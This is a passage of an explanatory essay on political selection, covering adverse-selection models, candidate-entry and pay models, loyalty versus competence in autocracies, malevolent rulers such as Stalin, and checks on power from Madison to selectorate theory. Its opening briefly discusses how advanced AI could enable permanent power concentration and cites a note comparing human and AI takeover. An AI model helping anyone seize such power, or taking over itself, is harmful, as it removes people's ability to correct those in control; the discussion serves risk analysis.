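# Who rises to power, and whether intelligence improves institutional decisions

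## What it means to select badly for power

Political selection is the process that determines who comes to hold power. Elections are the most familiar example, but it also happens in companies, armies, churches and one-party states. People have long asked whether those who rise are worse suited to their positions than those who don't. They have also disagreed about what leads to good decisions at the top. Some trust more intelligent people and deliberately designed rules, while others put more faith in custom or competition.

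People who study humanity's long-term future ask both questions together, because the more power one position holds, the more its holder's traits and judgement matter. A council, a court and the next election limit the damage a mayor with bad judgement can do, but a ruler who needs nobody's cooperation has no such limits. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, start from Hitler, Mao and Stalin and argue that similar people with more advanced technology could do permanent harm. By malevolence they mean high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate and deceive for one's own ends) or sadism. They treat all four as matters of degree, since mild versions are common. They concede that the evidence tying such leaders to wider ills such as war and corruption is "fairly weak", and that historians may look harder for cruelty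 in leaders who presided over catastrophes.

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours took up their argument in *Risks from malevolent actors*, and its later profile *Extreme power concentration* extends the worry from malice to poor judgement. The profile suggests that if the Victorians had been able to make their moral blind spots permanent policy, nobody could have corrected them later. Advanced AI makes such permanence conceivable because strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. That figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, and it rests largely on gut estimates.

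### From used cars to public office

Economists have a name for a process that draws in the wrong people, adverse selection, and their standard account of it concerns second-hand cars. Suppose half the used cars in a town are sound and half are "lemons", American slang for defective ones. A lemon is worth $1,000 to its owner and $2,000 to a buyer; a sound car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $6,000 to a buyer. If buyers could tell them apart, every car would find a new owner at a price that suited both sides. But only the sellers know which cars are which, so all cars fetch the same price, and a sensible buyer offers at most the average value, $4,000. No owner of a sound car will sell for that. The sound cars leave the market, buyers work out what remains, and the price drops to $2,000 or less. (The figures are illustrative; the two-quality version of the model comes from the Royal Swedish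 Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics.)

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) sets out the original model, in which the outcome is worse. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price *p* in that range, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. No trade takes place at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

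Akerlof took the term "adverse selection" from insurance textbooks. As a premium rises, healthy people let their policies lapse and the insurer keeps the customers who expect to claim. He used this to explain why older Americans struggled to buy medical cover. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, against 31% of those over 65. He also argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money cheated buyers lose and the value of the trade lost when honest sellers leave the market.

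Public office resembles this market in that candidates know more about their own honesty and competence than voters or an appointments board can, and the post usually carries the same salary and title whoever fills it. People with good alternatives may therefore stay away, like the owners of sound cars. The analogy is limited, though, because people also want office for reasons other than pay, and someone who enjoys giving orders may value it more than someone who would do the job well.

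Adverse selection also has a wider sense here than in economics, where it depends on hidden information. A party leader may know that a candidate is dishonest and still promote the candidate for the sake of loyalty. Akerlof noticed a similar difference when he compared the sale of bad used cars, or "lemons", with Gresham's law, the saying that bad money drives out good. People can presumably tell good coins from bad, but his car buyers cannot tell which cars are lemons. Selection for power is adverse in either situation if the process leaves out people who would have been better suited.

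### Who seeks power, whom selectors choose, who keeps it

A process can go wrong at three stages, and the first comes before anyone has cast a vote. The economist Persson (2020), in *Political Selection*, gives a simple model of who stands for a Swedish municipal council, where most members serve part-time alongside an ordinary job. Each person has some earning power and some public motive, meaning the value they place on serving. Council work slows a private career, but it also brings a chance of becoming mayor, which is a well-paid full-time post. A person stands if

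*p* ≥ *δγy* − *π*(*w* − (1 − *δ*)*γy*)

where *p* is the public motive, *y* present earnings, *γ* the factor by which earnings would grow outside politics, *δ* the share of later earnings that council service costs, *π* the chance of becoming mayor and *w* the mayor's pay. The first term on the right is the career loss. The second is the expected gain from the mayor's job.

To illustrate the formula, suppose that earnings grow by half, that serving on the council reduces later earnings by a fifth, and that one councillor in ten becomes mayor on a salary of 90,000. Someone who earns 40,000 will then stand if serving is worth at least 7,800 to them, while someone who earns 80,000 will stand only if it is worth at least 24,600. If earnings track ability and able people are no more public-spirited than anyone else, this first stage selects against ability. But the high earners who do stand must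 care a great deal about serving, so among them it selects for public spirit. Under the same formula, raising the mayor's pay attracts more able people but also lets in people who care less about serving.

For a seizure of power, the first stage probably matters even more. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, points out that the person to worry about is someone who would actually take over, not a random human, and that this selection effect could be very strong. 80,000 Hours expects the same. It mentions, but does not find compelling, the counterargument that reaching such a position might require unusual competence and that someone might take power reluctantly because the alternative looked worse.

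At the second stage, somebody chooses among those who came forward. Persson calls this the demand side, as opposed to the supply of candidates, and it can undo the damage of the first stage. If callous people were twice as likely as others to seek a post, but selectors were half as likely to pick them, callous people would be no more common among those who held the post than among those who could have sought it.

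Whether selectors can do this depends on what they can observe. Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 prize with Akerlof, studied how markets cope with hidden quality. Spence showed that a signal such as a degree can separate good applicants from bad even if it teaches nothing, provided that good applicants find it sufficiently easier to obtain. Stiglitz showed that the uninformed side can offer a menu of terms and learn from people's choices, as insurers do when they sell a cheap policy with a large deductible alongside an expensive one with full cover. Hard examinations can signal ability because able people find them easier. Honesty is harder to signal, because a skilled deceiver can manage a warm manner and a moving speech about service as easily as anyone else. Althaus and Baumann similarly complain that most measures of dark traits rely on interviews or questionnaires,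 which a clever malevolent person can answer falsely, and that even references from former colleagues may come from people the candidate has charmed.

The third stage determines who stays in power. Akerlof observed that guarantees, brand names and licences arise to protect buyers, and that customers can retaliate against a brand by refusing to buy again. Re-election works in roughly the same way. It lets voters remove a politician afterwards, though it does not reveal the politician's character beforehand. Rulers who can remove their rivals escape that check, and removing rivals comes more easily to some people than to others. Althaus and Baumann recount that Stalin repeatedly turned on former comrades and friends. Where survival depends on such acts, scrupulous rulers fall sooner, so few long-serving rulers will be scrupulous even if many scrupulous people once held office.

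Akerlof warned that the institutions that protect buyers tend to be large, so power can collect in them, "with ill consequences of their own". Similarly, in politics, a party that screens candidates well also becomes a gatekeeper, and the people who do the screening must themselves be selected.

Calling any of these stages adverse requires a neutral baseline, such as a lottery. Althaus and Baumann note that officials drawn at random, like hereditary monarchs, would be just as likely to be malevolent as the general population. Fierce competition may produce more malevolent officials than a lottery would, and careful selection may produce fewer. The judgment also depends on the comparison group, since members of parliament may be more able than the average citizen but less able than the people in their own parties who declined to stand.

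### Selection and the effect of office

Suppose a study finds that presidents lie more often than other people. Selection could explain this, since liars may seek the presidency, voters may prefer them, or honest presidents may lose office early. Presidents may also start out as truthful as anyone and learn to lie on the job. That would be an effect of office, a change in conduct caused by holding power. Researchers can't distinguish the two by observing people in power at a single point in time. They have to compare future leaders with their peers before any of them holds power, or follow the same people as they gain and lose it.

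The remedy depends on whether institutions select the wrong people or holding office makes people worse. If selection is at fault, better recruitment would help, but replacing one incumbent with another from the same pool would not. If office is at fault, even well-chosen people will deteriorate, so institutions need term limits and oversight.

Writers on extreme power disagree about whether holding it makes people behave worse or better. 80,000 Hours lists "power corrupts" as a danger separate from bad people reaching the top. It argues that a well-meaning ruler whose position is secure loses nothing by dropping other people's interests when they become inconvenient. Forethought suggests that conduct might instead improve, because much bad behaviour is a means to an end, and someone who already rules the world amid great abundance has less to gain from it. The two arguments rest on different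 guesses about why the ruler behaved well or badly before. Secure rulers no longer need to feign kindness or use cruelty to get what they want, so their conduct reflects what they wanted all along. If that is right, selection matters most when power is most secure.

### The parts of suitability

Being suited to power involves ability, honesty, concern for others and judgement, and a process can select well for one of these qualities and badly for another. Competitive examinations, for example, may fill a civil service with able people but do nothing to keep out dishonest ones. Friedrich Hayek's argument that the worst people rise in a centrally directed state was mainly about moral qualities, so a finding that politicians score well on intelligence tests would not refute it.

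Selecting well for one quality can make selecting badly for another more dangerous. Common measures of psychopathy combine cruelty and lack of guilt with impulsiveness and explosive anger. Althaus and Baumann think that cruel people who aren't impulsive are probably more dangerous than those who are, because they can plan and they avoid prison and diagnosis. If an organisation dismisses everyone who loses their temper, its managers will have more self-control, but any cruel people who remain will be the ones who know how to hide it.

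Competence also differs from good values in that a ruler can more easily get it from others. Forethought's note predicts that humans in supreme power will make serious blunders, but adds that a human who followed AI advice could do as well as an AI. Advisers can make up for a ruler's ignorance if the ruler listens, but it is much harder for them to make up for a ruler who does not care.

Another quality, representation, belongs to groups rather than individuals. According to Persson, competent politicians are more likely to reach a given goal, while a council that resembles the population can better balance different people's interests. A council of brilliant lawyers might be good at reaching goals but poor at balancing interests.

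### Standard deviations, correlations and six promotions

Most evidence on these matters is reported in two units. The first, the standard deviation (SD), measures how far scores typically lie from the average. For traits that follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average, about one in six lie more than one SD above it, and about 2 in 100 lie more than two SDs above it. Intelligence tests commonly set the average at 100 and the SD at 15, so a score of 115 is one SD above average.

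A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). If callousness and rank in a company correlated at 0.2, people one standard deviation above average in callousness would be, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation above average in rank. About 56 of every 100 people with above-average callousness would hold above-average rank, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.5, about 67 would. Neither correlation would show whether callousness led to higher rank or higher rank led to callousness.

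Small average differences matter more at the extremes. If executives averaged a fifth of a standard deviation above everyone else in callousness, with the same spread, the difference would be too small to notice in everyday contact. But about 3.6% of executives would be more than two standard deviations above the population average, compared with 2.3% of the population.

Repeated rounds of promotion can turn a small advantage into a large one. Suppose 2% of an organisation's entrants have a trait that multiplies their odds of each promotion by 1.3. When few candidates win each promotion, people with the trait are promoted about 1.3 times as often as people without it. The ratio of people with the trait to people without it starts at 2 to 98, and each round multiplies it by about 1.3. Six rounds multiply it by about 4.8 (1.3⁶), which brings it to about 1 to 10, so about 9% of the people at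 the top have the trait. This can happen without anyone knowingly favouring the trait, and the first round raises its share only from 2% to about 2.6%.

The final share depends heavily on the size of the advantage. It is 3.5% with a multiplier of 1.1 and 19% with a multiplier of 1.5. Positive selection would make a bad trait rarer in the same way. If the trait's odds are divided by 1.3 six times, its share falls from 2% to about 0.4%. Even in the 9% case, ten out of every eleven people at the top do not have the trait.

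The calculation assumes that the advantage is equal at every step and independent of what happened at earlier ones, that everyone starts at the bottom, and that nobody gains or loses the trait on the way up. Real careers may break all of these assumptions. For example, charm that works on strangers may work less well on colleagues who have known someone for ten years. If an advantage of 1.3 over the first three promotions turned into an equal handicap over the last three, the share would end where it began, at 2%. Evidence from real careers is needed to establish whether any trait carries an advantage as large as 1.3 and keeps it for six promotions in a row.

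## The view that the worst rise

Writers who make the classic arguments that power goes to the wrong people start from what an office offers and demands, and infer what kind of person will want it, win it and keep it. They do not rely on records of real careers. They variously use "the worst" to mean people who are too eager for power, too ruthless, too dishonest or not very able.

Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, criticises people who are eager to rule. Socrates, the main speaker, says that nobody takes on the trouble of governing for nothing. Most people want money or honour. Good people care little for either, but they will govern to avoid the penalty of being ruled by someone worse. In a city of only good people, he says, citizens would compete to avoid office as keenly as they now compete to get it.

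His main reason, given later in the dialogue, is that people who have nothing better in their lives than office will fight over it, and the fight ruins both them and the city. Philosophers do have something better, so the city must compel them to take their turn ruling. Plato requires more than reluctance, however. His rulers must be at least fifty before they take charge, after decades of study, lesser posts and trials that eliminate most of the candidates.

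Modern versions tend to keep the reluctance without the training. In *Can We Pick Better Leaders?*, the economist Arnold Kling praises American party leaders for drafting Dwight Eisenhower as a presidential candidate. He argues that winning a nomination now takes so much work that a candidate has to crave power. But once reluctance counts in a candidate's favour, eager people have a reason to fake it. The party leaders who do the drafting also hold power, and may have sought it eagerly themselves.

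### Hayek on planned societies

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist working in Britain, argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that totalitarian systems themselves favour cruel people. In the chapter "Why the Worst Get on Top", he rejected the idea that totalitarian states were cruel only because cruel people happened to run them, and that decent people could run a similar system decently.

Hayek argued that anyone who wants to impose one plan on a whole society needs a large, disciplined group that agrees about nearly everything. He gave three reasons to expect the worst elements of a society to form this group. First, educated people differ more in their tastes and opinions, so a leader will find more agreement among people with lower standards. Second, the leader can add docile and gullible people, who have no firm convictions and will accept ready-made ones if they hear them often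 enough. Third, people agree more easily on hating an enemy than on any positive task, so a leader who wants unity will supply an enemy.

Hayek also argued that the work favors people without scruples. If the plan's goal outranks everything else, officials may do anything to serve it, and some will have to deceive, spy on or imprison people. Those with scruples refuse or resign, and those without them win promotion. Such jobs offer little reward apart from the enjoyment of power. Hayek cited the American economist Frank Knight, who thought that people who dislike power were about as likely to gain it in such a system as a tender-hearted person was to become whipping-master on a slave plantation.

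Hayek's argument about the work seems stronger than his argument about followers. Althaus and Baumann list famous intellectuals who praised authoritarian leaders, including George Bernard Shaw and Martin Heidegger, which is hard to reconcile with Hayek's faith in education.

Hayek was writing about centrally planned and totalitarian states, and others extended his conclusion to democracies. In *The Reason of Rules*, Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan compared political power to a monopoly right that goes to the highest bidder. John Meadowcroft sets out their reasoning in *Why do the worst get on top?*, an article for the IEA, a British free-market institute. The people who expect to gain most from power will bid the most time and effort for it, and are likely to be those who would exploit it most ruthlessly. Meadowcroft adds that people who want power for personal gain may have to hold office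 themselves to get it, whereas someone who wants better schools can be satisfied if another person builds them. However, the comparison overlooks the fact that voters, unlike an auctioneer, care who wins.

### Why able people may not run

Caselli and Morelli (2004), in *Bad politicians*, argue that a democracy can end up with bad politicians even if all its voters prefer good ones and can recognise them, because the good ones do not stand. Suppose that an office is worth 70 to whoever holds it, counting pay and esteem. An able person who earns 90 outside politics would lose 20 by serving, and so does not stand. A less able person who earns 50 would gain 20, and so stands and is elected because voters have no other candidate.

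Their model also includes the cost of campaigning, which candidates pay whether they win or lose. An able person runs if

*P*(*π* − *λ*) ≥ *φ*

where *P* is the chance of winning, *π* the value of the office, *λ* the able person's outside income and *φ* the cost of the campaign. Less able people with the same chance of winning meet the condition more easily, because their outside income is smaller.

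Higher pay attracts the able person only if it makes the office worth more to them than their alternative. Raising the office's value from 70 to 85 only increases the less able holder's gain. At 95, the able person gains 5 by serving and therefore runs, and voters who can tell the two apart elect the better one. If running costs 4 and the chance of winning is one in two, the threshold rises and the office has to be worth 98.

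High pay can do less to bring able people into office when some candidates can fool the voters. Suppose that a fifth of potential candidates are able, and that campaigns give voters the right impression of a candidate four times out of five. Among 100 potential candidates, 16 of the 20 able ones will seem able, but so will 16 of the 80 less able ones. Even if the office pays so well that everyone runs, half of the winners will be less able people.

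Caselli and Morelli's *Bad Politicians* (2001), an earlier version of the paper, covers people who differ in both honesty and ability. If a dishonest office holder can take a further 25 in bribes, the example has four kinds of people, shown here without campaign costs.

| Potential candidate | Outside income | Value of office, bribes included | Runs if pay and esteem exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and able | 90 | 70 | 90 |
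| Dishonest and able | 90 | 95 | 65 |
| Honest and less able | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Dishonest and less able | 50 | 95 | 25 |

When the pay and esteem of office are worth 70, everyone runs except the honest and able people voters most want. Voters have to choose between honest candidates of modest ability and able candidates who steal. Raising pay and esteem above 90 brings in the honest and able, but a smaller rise can make the people elected less honest. For example, voters can fill every seat with honest people at 60, but a rise to 70 draws in able candidates who steal, and voters who value ability may elect a few of them.

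Whether able or honest candidates become scarce first depends on the size of the bribes. In this example bribes are worth 25, less than the 40 by which able people out-earn the rest, so able candidates become scarce first. Caselli and Morelli think it more realistic that bribes exceed the difference in earnings. If bribes were worth 60 and the office itself only 45, honest people would stay out whether or not they were able, while able but dishonest people would still run, so voters could elect able candidates but not honest ones.

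A firm short of engineers can raise their pay, but politicians set their own pay. Less able incumbents may keep it low, because better pay would attract rivals who could beat them. Bad colleagues also reduce the prestige of an office and frustrate competent people who join. In Caselli and Morelli's model, two otherwise identical countries can end up with good or bad politicians depending on which kind they started with. Caselli and Morelli also looked at American state legislatures between 1980 and 1998 and found that salaries changed in only 41% of state-years. About 83% of the changes came in election years, so legislators did not usually raise their own pay as soon as they took office. These findings fit the assumption that pay is slow to adjust, but they do not show that incumbents held it down to keep rivals out.

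The example also leaves out the public motive in Persson's model, which could draw honest and able people into politics just as bribes draw in the able thief. Whether the models describe real politics depends on which motive is more common among able people. Swedish records of politicians' abilities, discussed later, are evidence against the models.

Messner and Polborn (2003), in *Paying Politicians*, show that caring about the result can also keep able people out. They study a single post in a small group, such as a seat on a university committee, where everyone benefits if the job is done well and the best willing candidate wins. A strong candidate can leave the job to someone weaker, whereas a weak candidate wins only if nobody better runs, and so must choose between serving and leaving the post empty.

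In one of their examples, the weakest potential candidate would do work worth 1 to each member of the group, and the others would do work worth up to 1.4. The job is unpaid, and its burden in time and trouble is at least 0.5 for whoever does it. The weakest person will serve unless the burden turns out to be very high, which happens 2% of the time, so everyone else gets at least 0.98 on average by not running. They would get at most 0.9 (1.4 − 0.5) by serving. As a result, only the weakest person runs, however many better candidates there are. An organiser who could approach people one at a time would get a better result by asking the best person last, when that person's refusal would leave the job undone.

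A small pay rise can make matters worse by discouraging better candidates. Suppose that one candidate would do work worth 1.2 and another work worth 1, and that pay of 0.1 raises the chance that the weaker one runs from 50% to 80%. Without pay, the stronger candidate serves if the personal burden is below 0.7 (1.2 − 0.5). With pay, the burden has to be below 0.5 (1.2 + 0.1 − 0.8), because the expected value of leaving the job to the weaker candidate has risen by 0.3, which is more than the pay. A large enough rise reverses the effect by making the job attractive in itself. Messner and Polborn accept that this effect matters less in a national parliament, where one member hardly changes the overall quality.

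The salaries of members of the European Parliament differed by as much as a factor of ten until a law made them equal. Harmon, Kamenica and Monk (2013) used this change in *Labor Supply of Politicians* to study the effects of pay. They found that higher salaries made members more likely to run for re-election but lowered the quality of those elected, as measured by the colleges they had attended. Caselli and Morelli's model predicts that higher pay would raise quality. College is only a rough measure of ability, though, and doesn't measure honesty. In so large a parliament, free-riding of the kind Messner and Polborn describe is unlikely to explain the decline in quality.

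### Why rulers may prefer less competent subordinates

Voters in these models want good candidates, but a ruler choosing subordinates may not. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin made this argument in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. A competent vizier (a sultan's chief minister) can tell when the ruler is in real danger. That makes the vizier useful, but it also means the vizier knows when a plot would succeed.

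To illustrate the later model in Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023), suppose a ruler facing a challenger is truly vulnerable one time in five. An adviser who honestly warns of the danger keeps a wage of 10. One who hides it gets whatever the challenger offered if the ruler falls, but suffers a punishment of 30 if the ruler survives.

An expert adviser notices every real danger and raises no false alarms. When the expert sees danger, betrayal is certain to work, so any offer above 10 is enough to buy the expert. A mediocre adviser also notices every real danger, but raises a false alarm half the time when the ruler is safe. When this adviser sees danger, it is real only one time in three, so the challenger has to offer more than 90 to make betrayal worthwhile. The mediocre adviser is therefore more loyal, but the false alarms lead the ruler to take expensive precautions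 against threats that do not exist.

Whether a ruler gains by choosing loyal advisers over competent ones depends on what happens to rulers who fall. A ruler who could retire in peace may risk betrayal to get good advice. One who has crushed opponents can expect the same treatment from them, and so has more reason to choose advisers who are loyal because they know less. Repression makes a challenge less likely but makes losing one more dangerous for the ruler, and the advice gets worse over time. Egorov and Sonin use this to explain how autocrats surrounded by councils and professional staff still make ruinous decisions. Their examples include Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

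They cite several empirical studies that found a trade-off between loyalty and competence. They also mention an exception, Francisco Franco, whose government brought in technocrats to reform the Spanish economy in the late 1950s, long after he had taken power. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), a co-author of the original paper called it a "toy model", good for illustrating how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. The argument is also about subordinates, not rulers, and a ruler who appoints mediocre advisers for this reason may be very shrewd. But it still bears on later rulers, because many of them come from the inner circle.

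### Malevolent rulers and the case of Stalin

Althaus and Baumann are concerned more with cruelty and deceit than with incompetence. They argue that malevolent people seek power more than others do, are better at winning it and do more harm with it.

The claim about seeking power follows partly from how psychologists define the traits, since narcissism and Machiavellianism often involve an obsession with power or fame. The political scientist Brian Klaas gives another reason in *How many politicians are psychopaths?*, an article in his newsletter, The Garden of Forking Paths. When he asks audiences who would swap careers with a member of Congress or Parliament, few people raise their hands. The others mention the fundraising, the hostile scrutiny and the loss of family life. Those drawbacks do not deter someone who would put up with anything for power. In the earlier pay example, a person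 who got pleasure worth 25 from giving orders would run for the same reason as the able thief.

Proponents of this view argue that ruthless people have more ways to win power. *Leaders Are Worse Than Average*, a 2020 opinion essay in Quillette, takes this argument from Machiavelli, who advised princes to appear merciful and faithful but to be ready to act otherwise. Machiavelli was writing about Renaissance Italy, where rivals killed each other. The essay extends his argument to American presidents but supports this only with examples. Althaus and Baumann expect the advantage to depend on the setting. They think people who will not murder or betray are at a serious disadvantage in a revolution or wherever the law is weak, but that democracies plausibly select more trustworthy leaders.

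On harm, they cite studies linking dark traits to risk-taking, threats and support for political violence. They also note that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less damage.

Stalin's rise fits the argument well in many respects. The Bolsheviks had taken power in a coup and kept it through a civil war. In 1922 Stalin became the party's general secretary, a seemingly clerical post that gave him great influence over appointments. Lenin, seriously ill, dictated a note warning about the power Stalin had gathered, and soon added that Stalin was too rude and that the party should replace him. Senior party members learned of the note in 1924, after Lenin's death, and kept Stalin on. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev wanted his help against Leon Trotsky. Stalin then sided with Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, defeated Bukharin by the end of 1929, and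 later had all four men killed.

But a readiness to betray allies is only one possible explanation of Stalin's success. Control over appointments would have helped any capable organiser. His rivals were not gentle either. Trotsky, for example, had published a defence of revolutionary terror in 1920. Stalin may have been crueller than the average Russian but not much crueller than the men he beat, so cruelty may not explain why he beat them. Hayek's account would also fit Stalin's rise, since a party that ruled by force would have rewarded ruthlessness in whoever led it. And much of the evidence of Stalin's cruelty dates from after he had won, so some of that cruelty may have been an effect of holding power.

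Even if malevolence did bring Stalin to power, we cannot tell from a few notorious rulers how common such rulers are. Althaus and Baumann name ten dictators with clearly malevolent traits, among them Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and Nicolae Ceaușescu, and say there were many others. Suppose a thousand people ruled countries during the twentieth century, and 2% of them were malevolent, the same share as in the general population. There would have been 20 malevolent rulers, twice as many as on the list, even though the selection process had not favoured them. To show that the process did favour them, someone would have to assess the lesser-known rulers as well as the infamous ones.

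Althaus and Baumann also name autocrats who seemed more benevolent and did some good, including Lee Kuan Yew, Marcus Aurelius and Juan Carlos I of Spain. An emperor adopted Marcus Aurelius as his heir and Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, so neither fought his way to power. This fits the idea that open struggle favours the ruthless, but two selected examples are no better as statistical evidence than ten dictators.

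The concern about harm depends much less on how common malevolent rulers are. Even choosing rulers by lottery would occasionally give a malevolent person supreme power, and one such person is enough to kill millions. Removing that danger would take either a selection process that screens such people out or an office with less power.

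## The views that selection can work and that limits on office matter more

In February 1788, James Madison argued for both remedies in newspaper essays written to persuade New Yorkers to accept the proposed American constitution. The essays are now part of *The Federalist*. On 6 February he explained how dividing power could protect a republic from ambitious officials, and on 19 February why elections would tend to produce trustworthy ones. Alexander Hamilton also claimed both essays, but historians generally credit Madison. Later writers have mostly developed one idea or the other.

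### Choosing good people

The later essay, Madison's *The Federalist 57* (1788), answers the charge that the House of Representatives would fill with ambitious men who cared little for ordinary people. Madison wrote that every constitution should first find rulers with the "most wisdom to discern, and most virtue to pursue" the common good, and then keep them virtuous in office. He presumed that people who win their neighbours' votes usually have some of the qualities that merit those votes. He thought large districts would help, because five or six thousand voters are more likely than five or six hundred to have a fit candidate among them, and are harder to bribe.

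Madison expected elected representatives to feel grateful to the voters and, out of vanity, attached to the system that had honoured them. They would also have to live under the laws they passed. He thought all of this insufficient without frequent elections, which would make representatives start thinking about losing office before power had time to change them.

Many economists later dropped the first half of this programme. James Buchanan, who had compared political power to a monopoly right at auction, wrote that improving politics means reforming its rules, not selecting "morally superior agents". Timothy Besley of the London School of Economics disagreed. His *Political Selection* (2005) argues that institutions systematically influence who rises, and his lecture *Paying Politicians: Theory and Evidence* shows how one election can both select good politicians and restrain bad ones.

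Besley's model has two kinds of politician. Congruent politicians want what voters want. Dissonant ones gain from doing something else, such as taking bribes. Voters cannot tell them apart at first, but they can see whether a first term went well, and they re-elect the incumbent if it did. Nobody may serve more than two terms. A dissonant politician therefore has nothing to lose in the second term and always misbehaves. In the first term, the same politician behaves well if the temptation is worth less than being re-elected. The chance that a re-elected politician is congruent is

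*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*b*)

where *c* is the share of congruent people among new politicians and *b* the chance that a dissonant one behaves well in the first term.

Suppose that half of new politicians are congruent and that dissonant ones behave well one time in five. Out of 100 newcomers, 60 will do what voters want and win a second term. Of those 60, 50 are congruent, so the election raises the congruent share from 50% to 83%. If everyone served a single term, the share would stay at 50% and every dissonant politician would misbehave.

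Higher pay gives dissonant politicians more to lose. If they now behave well two times in five, 70 of the 100 first terms go well, but voters learn less from good conduct, and only 50 of the 70 politicians they re-elect are congruent. Voters still gain slightly, getting what they want in about 71% of all terms instead of 69%.

Parties can watch candidates for much longer than voters can. Persson reports that 72% of Sweden's members of parliament in 2010 had previously been municipal councillors for the same party. In the earlier campaign example, a fifth of candidates were able, voters got the right impression four times out of five, and half of the winners were less able. If a party instead observed each candidate in three separate jobs, judged each job with the same accuracy, and promoted only those who looked able every time, about 94% of the people it promoted would be able. This works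 only if the mistakes are independent, because three observations are no better than one if the same charming people fool every supervisor.

The party also has to want good candidates. Besley points out that it may not want them if its leaders share in what office holders take for themselves.

Those who think selection can work also expect many able people to want office for reasons other than pay. Persson found that able people stood even for Swedish parties with little chance of winning the mayor's job, which suggests that some of them want to serve. If this motive is strong enough, Besley's usual advice about pay reverses. Low pay would attract mostly people who care about the work, and raising it would increase the share who don't. There could then be a case for amateur politicians who earn as little as possible.

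Status is another reward. Geoffrey Brennan, who wrote the auction argument with Buchanan, later came to see esteem as a powerful motive in politics, as Boettke and Coyne (2009) recount in *Best case, worst case, and the golden mean in political economy*. People can gain status through competence, which researchers call prestige, or through intimidation, which they call dominance. Young surgeons defer to a skilled colleague because they want to learn, but they defer to a bully only while the bully can damage their careers. Prestige should therefore count for more, and dominance for less, where people can leave or complain.

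Voters may care about character too. *Democratic Devices and Desires*, by Brennan and Alan Hamlin, compares voting with shopping. Someone who refuses to buy running shoes from a sweatshop gives up shoes they might have liked. But a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gives up practically nothing by choosing the more honest candidate. Brennan and Hamlin conclude that successful candidates will on average be more virtuous than the people who elect them. Roger Congleton, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, was not convinced. Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon and Bill Clinton all kept supporters who liked their policies after their deviousness became well known, and Jimmy Carter lost to Ronald Reagan in 1980 despite a reputation for stricter moral principles. These examples show that policy can outweigh character, but they are too few to establish what voters usually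 reward.

### When selectors reward confidence

The most serious problem for this view is that selectors may reward confidence instead of competence. They can hear how sure a candidate sounds long before they see results. In Besley's model, if voters re-elected people for sounding confident, dissonant politicians would have no reason to behave well, and second terms would go no better than first ones. If dissonant politicians were also twice as likely to sound confident, elections would favor them, and only a third of re-elected politicians would be congruent.

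How much this matters probably depends on how quickly results appear and how clearly they can be attributed to one person. Residents soon find out whether a mayor has cleared the snow, but the effects of a president's economic policy may take years to appear, and voters may then credit them to someone else. Bryan Caplan, in *The Red Herring of Principal-Agent Problems*, puts much of the blame on voters, who he says give politicians bad incentives and then complain about the results. Another of Besley's critics, Randall Holcombe, doubts that principled politicians would get as far as re-election, because politicians build coalitions by trading favours and principled people have nothing to trade.

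### Designing for knaves

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume endorsed the maxim that whoever designs a government should suppose every man to be "a knave" who acts only from private interest, though he did not think everyone was dishonest. He admitted that it seems strange for a maxim to be "true in politics" and "false in fact", and gave two reasons why it can be. First, people are less honest in public roles than in private ones, because their own party will approve of whatever serves it and they learn to ignore everyone else. Second, assemblies decide by majority, so if 51 members of a 100-seat senate follow their private interest, the senate votes as it would if all 100 did.

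Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788) designs a government around this suspicion. Because people are not angels, a government run by them has to control itself as well as the people it governs. Madison considered elections the main control on government, but he also wanted "auxiliary precautions." Each branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for its pay. Its members then have the means and a selfish reason to resist when another branch tries to take over their powers. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Because the legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, he would divide it into two houses that voters choose in different ways. Dividing power between the states and the federal government adds another check.

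Lord Acton's remark, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," is about judging people who already have power. It comes from an 1887 letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Acton, a Catholic historian, was writing to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican one, whose history of the papacy he thought far too gentle on the popes who had set up the Inquisition. Creighton wanted historians to give rulers the benefit of the doubt. Acton replied that any presumption should go against rulers and should grow with their power.

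People now quote Acton's line that power tends to corrupt as a claim about the effect of office. But in his next sentence Acton calls great men "almost always bad men", even when they have only influence and no authority, which sounds more like a claim about who becomes great. His evidence was a list of rulers and churchmen who had committed crimes, which has the same weakness as a list of notorious dictators.

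### Selectorate theory

Hume and Madison asked what a selfish official would do under different rules. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues answered this question mathematically in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002). Their theory describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (*S*) is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the party members in a one-party state. The winning coalition (*W*) is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

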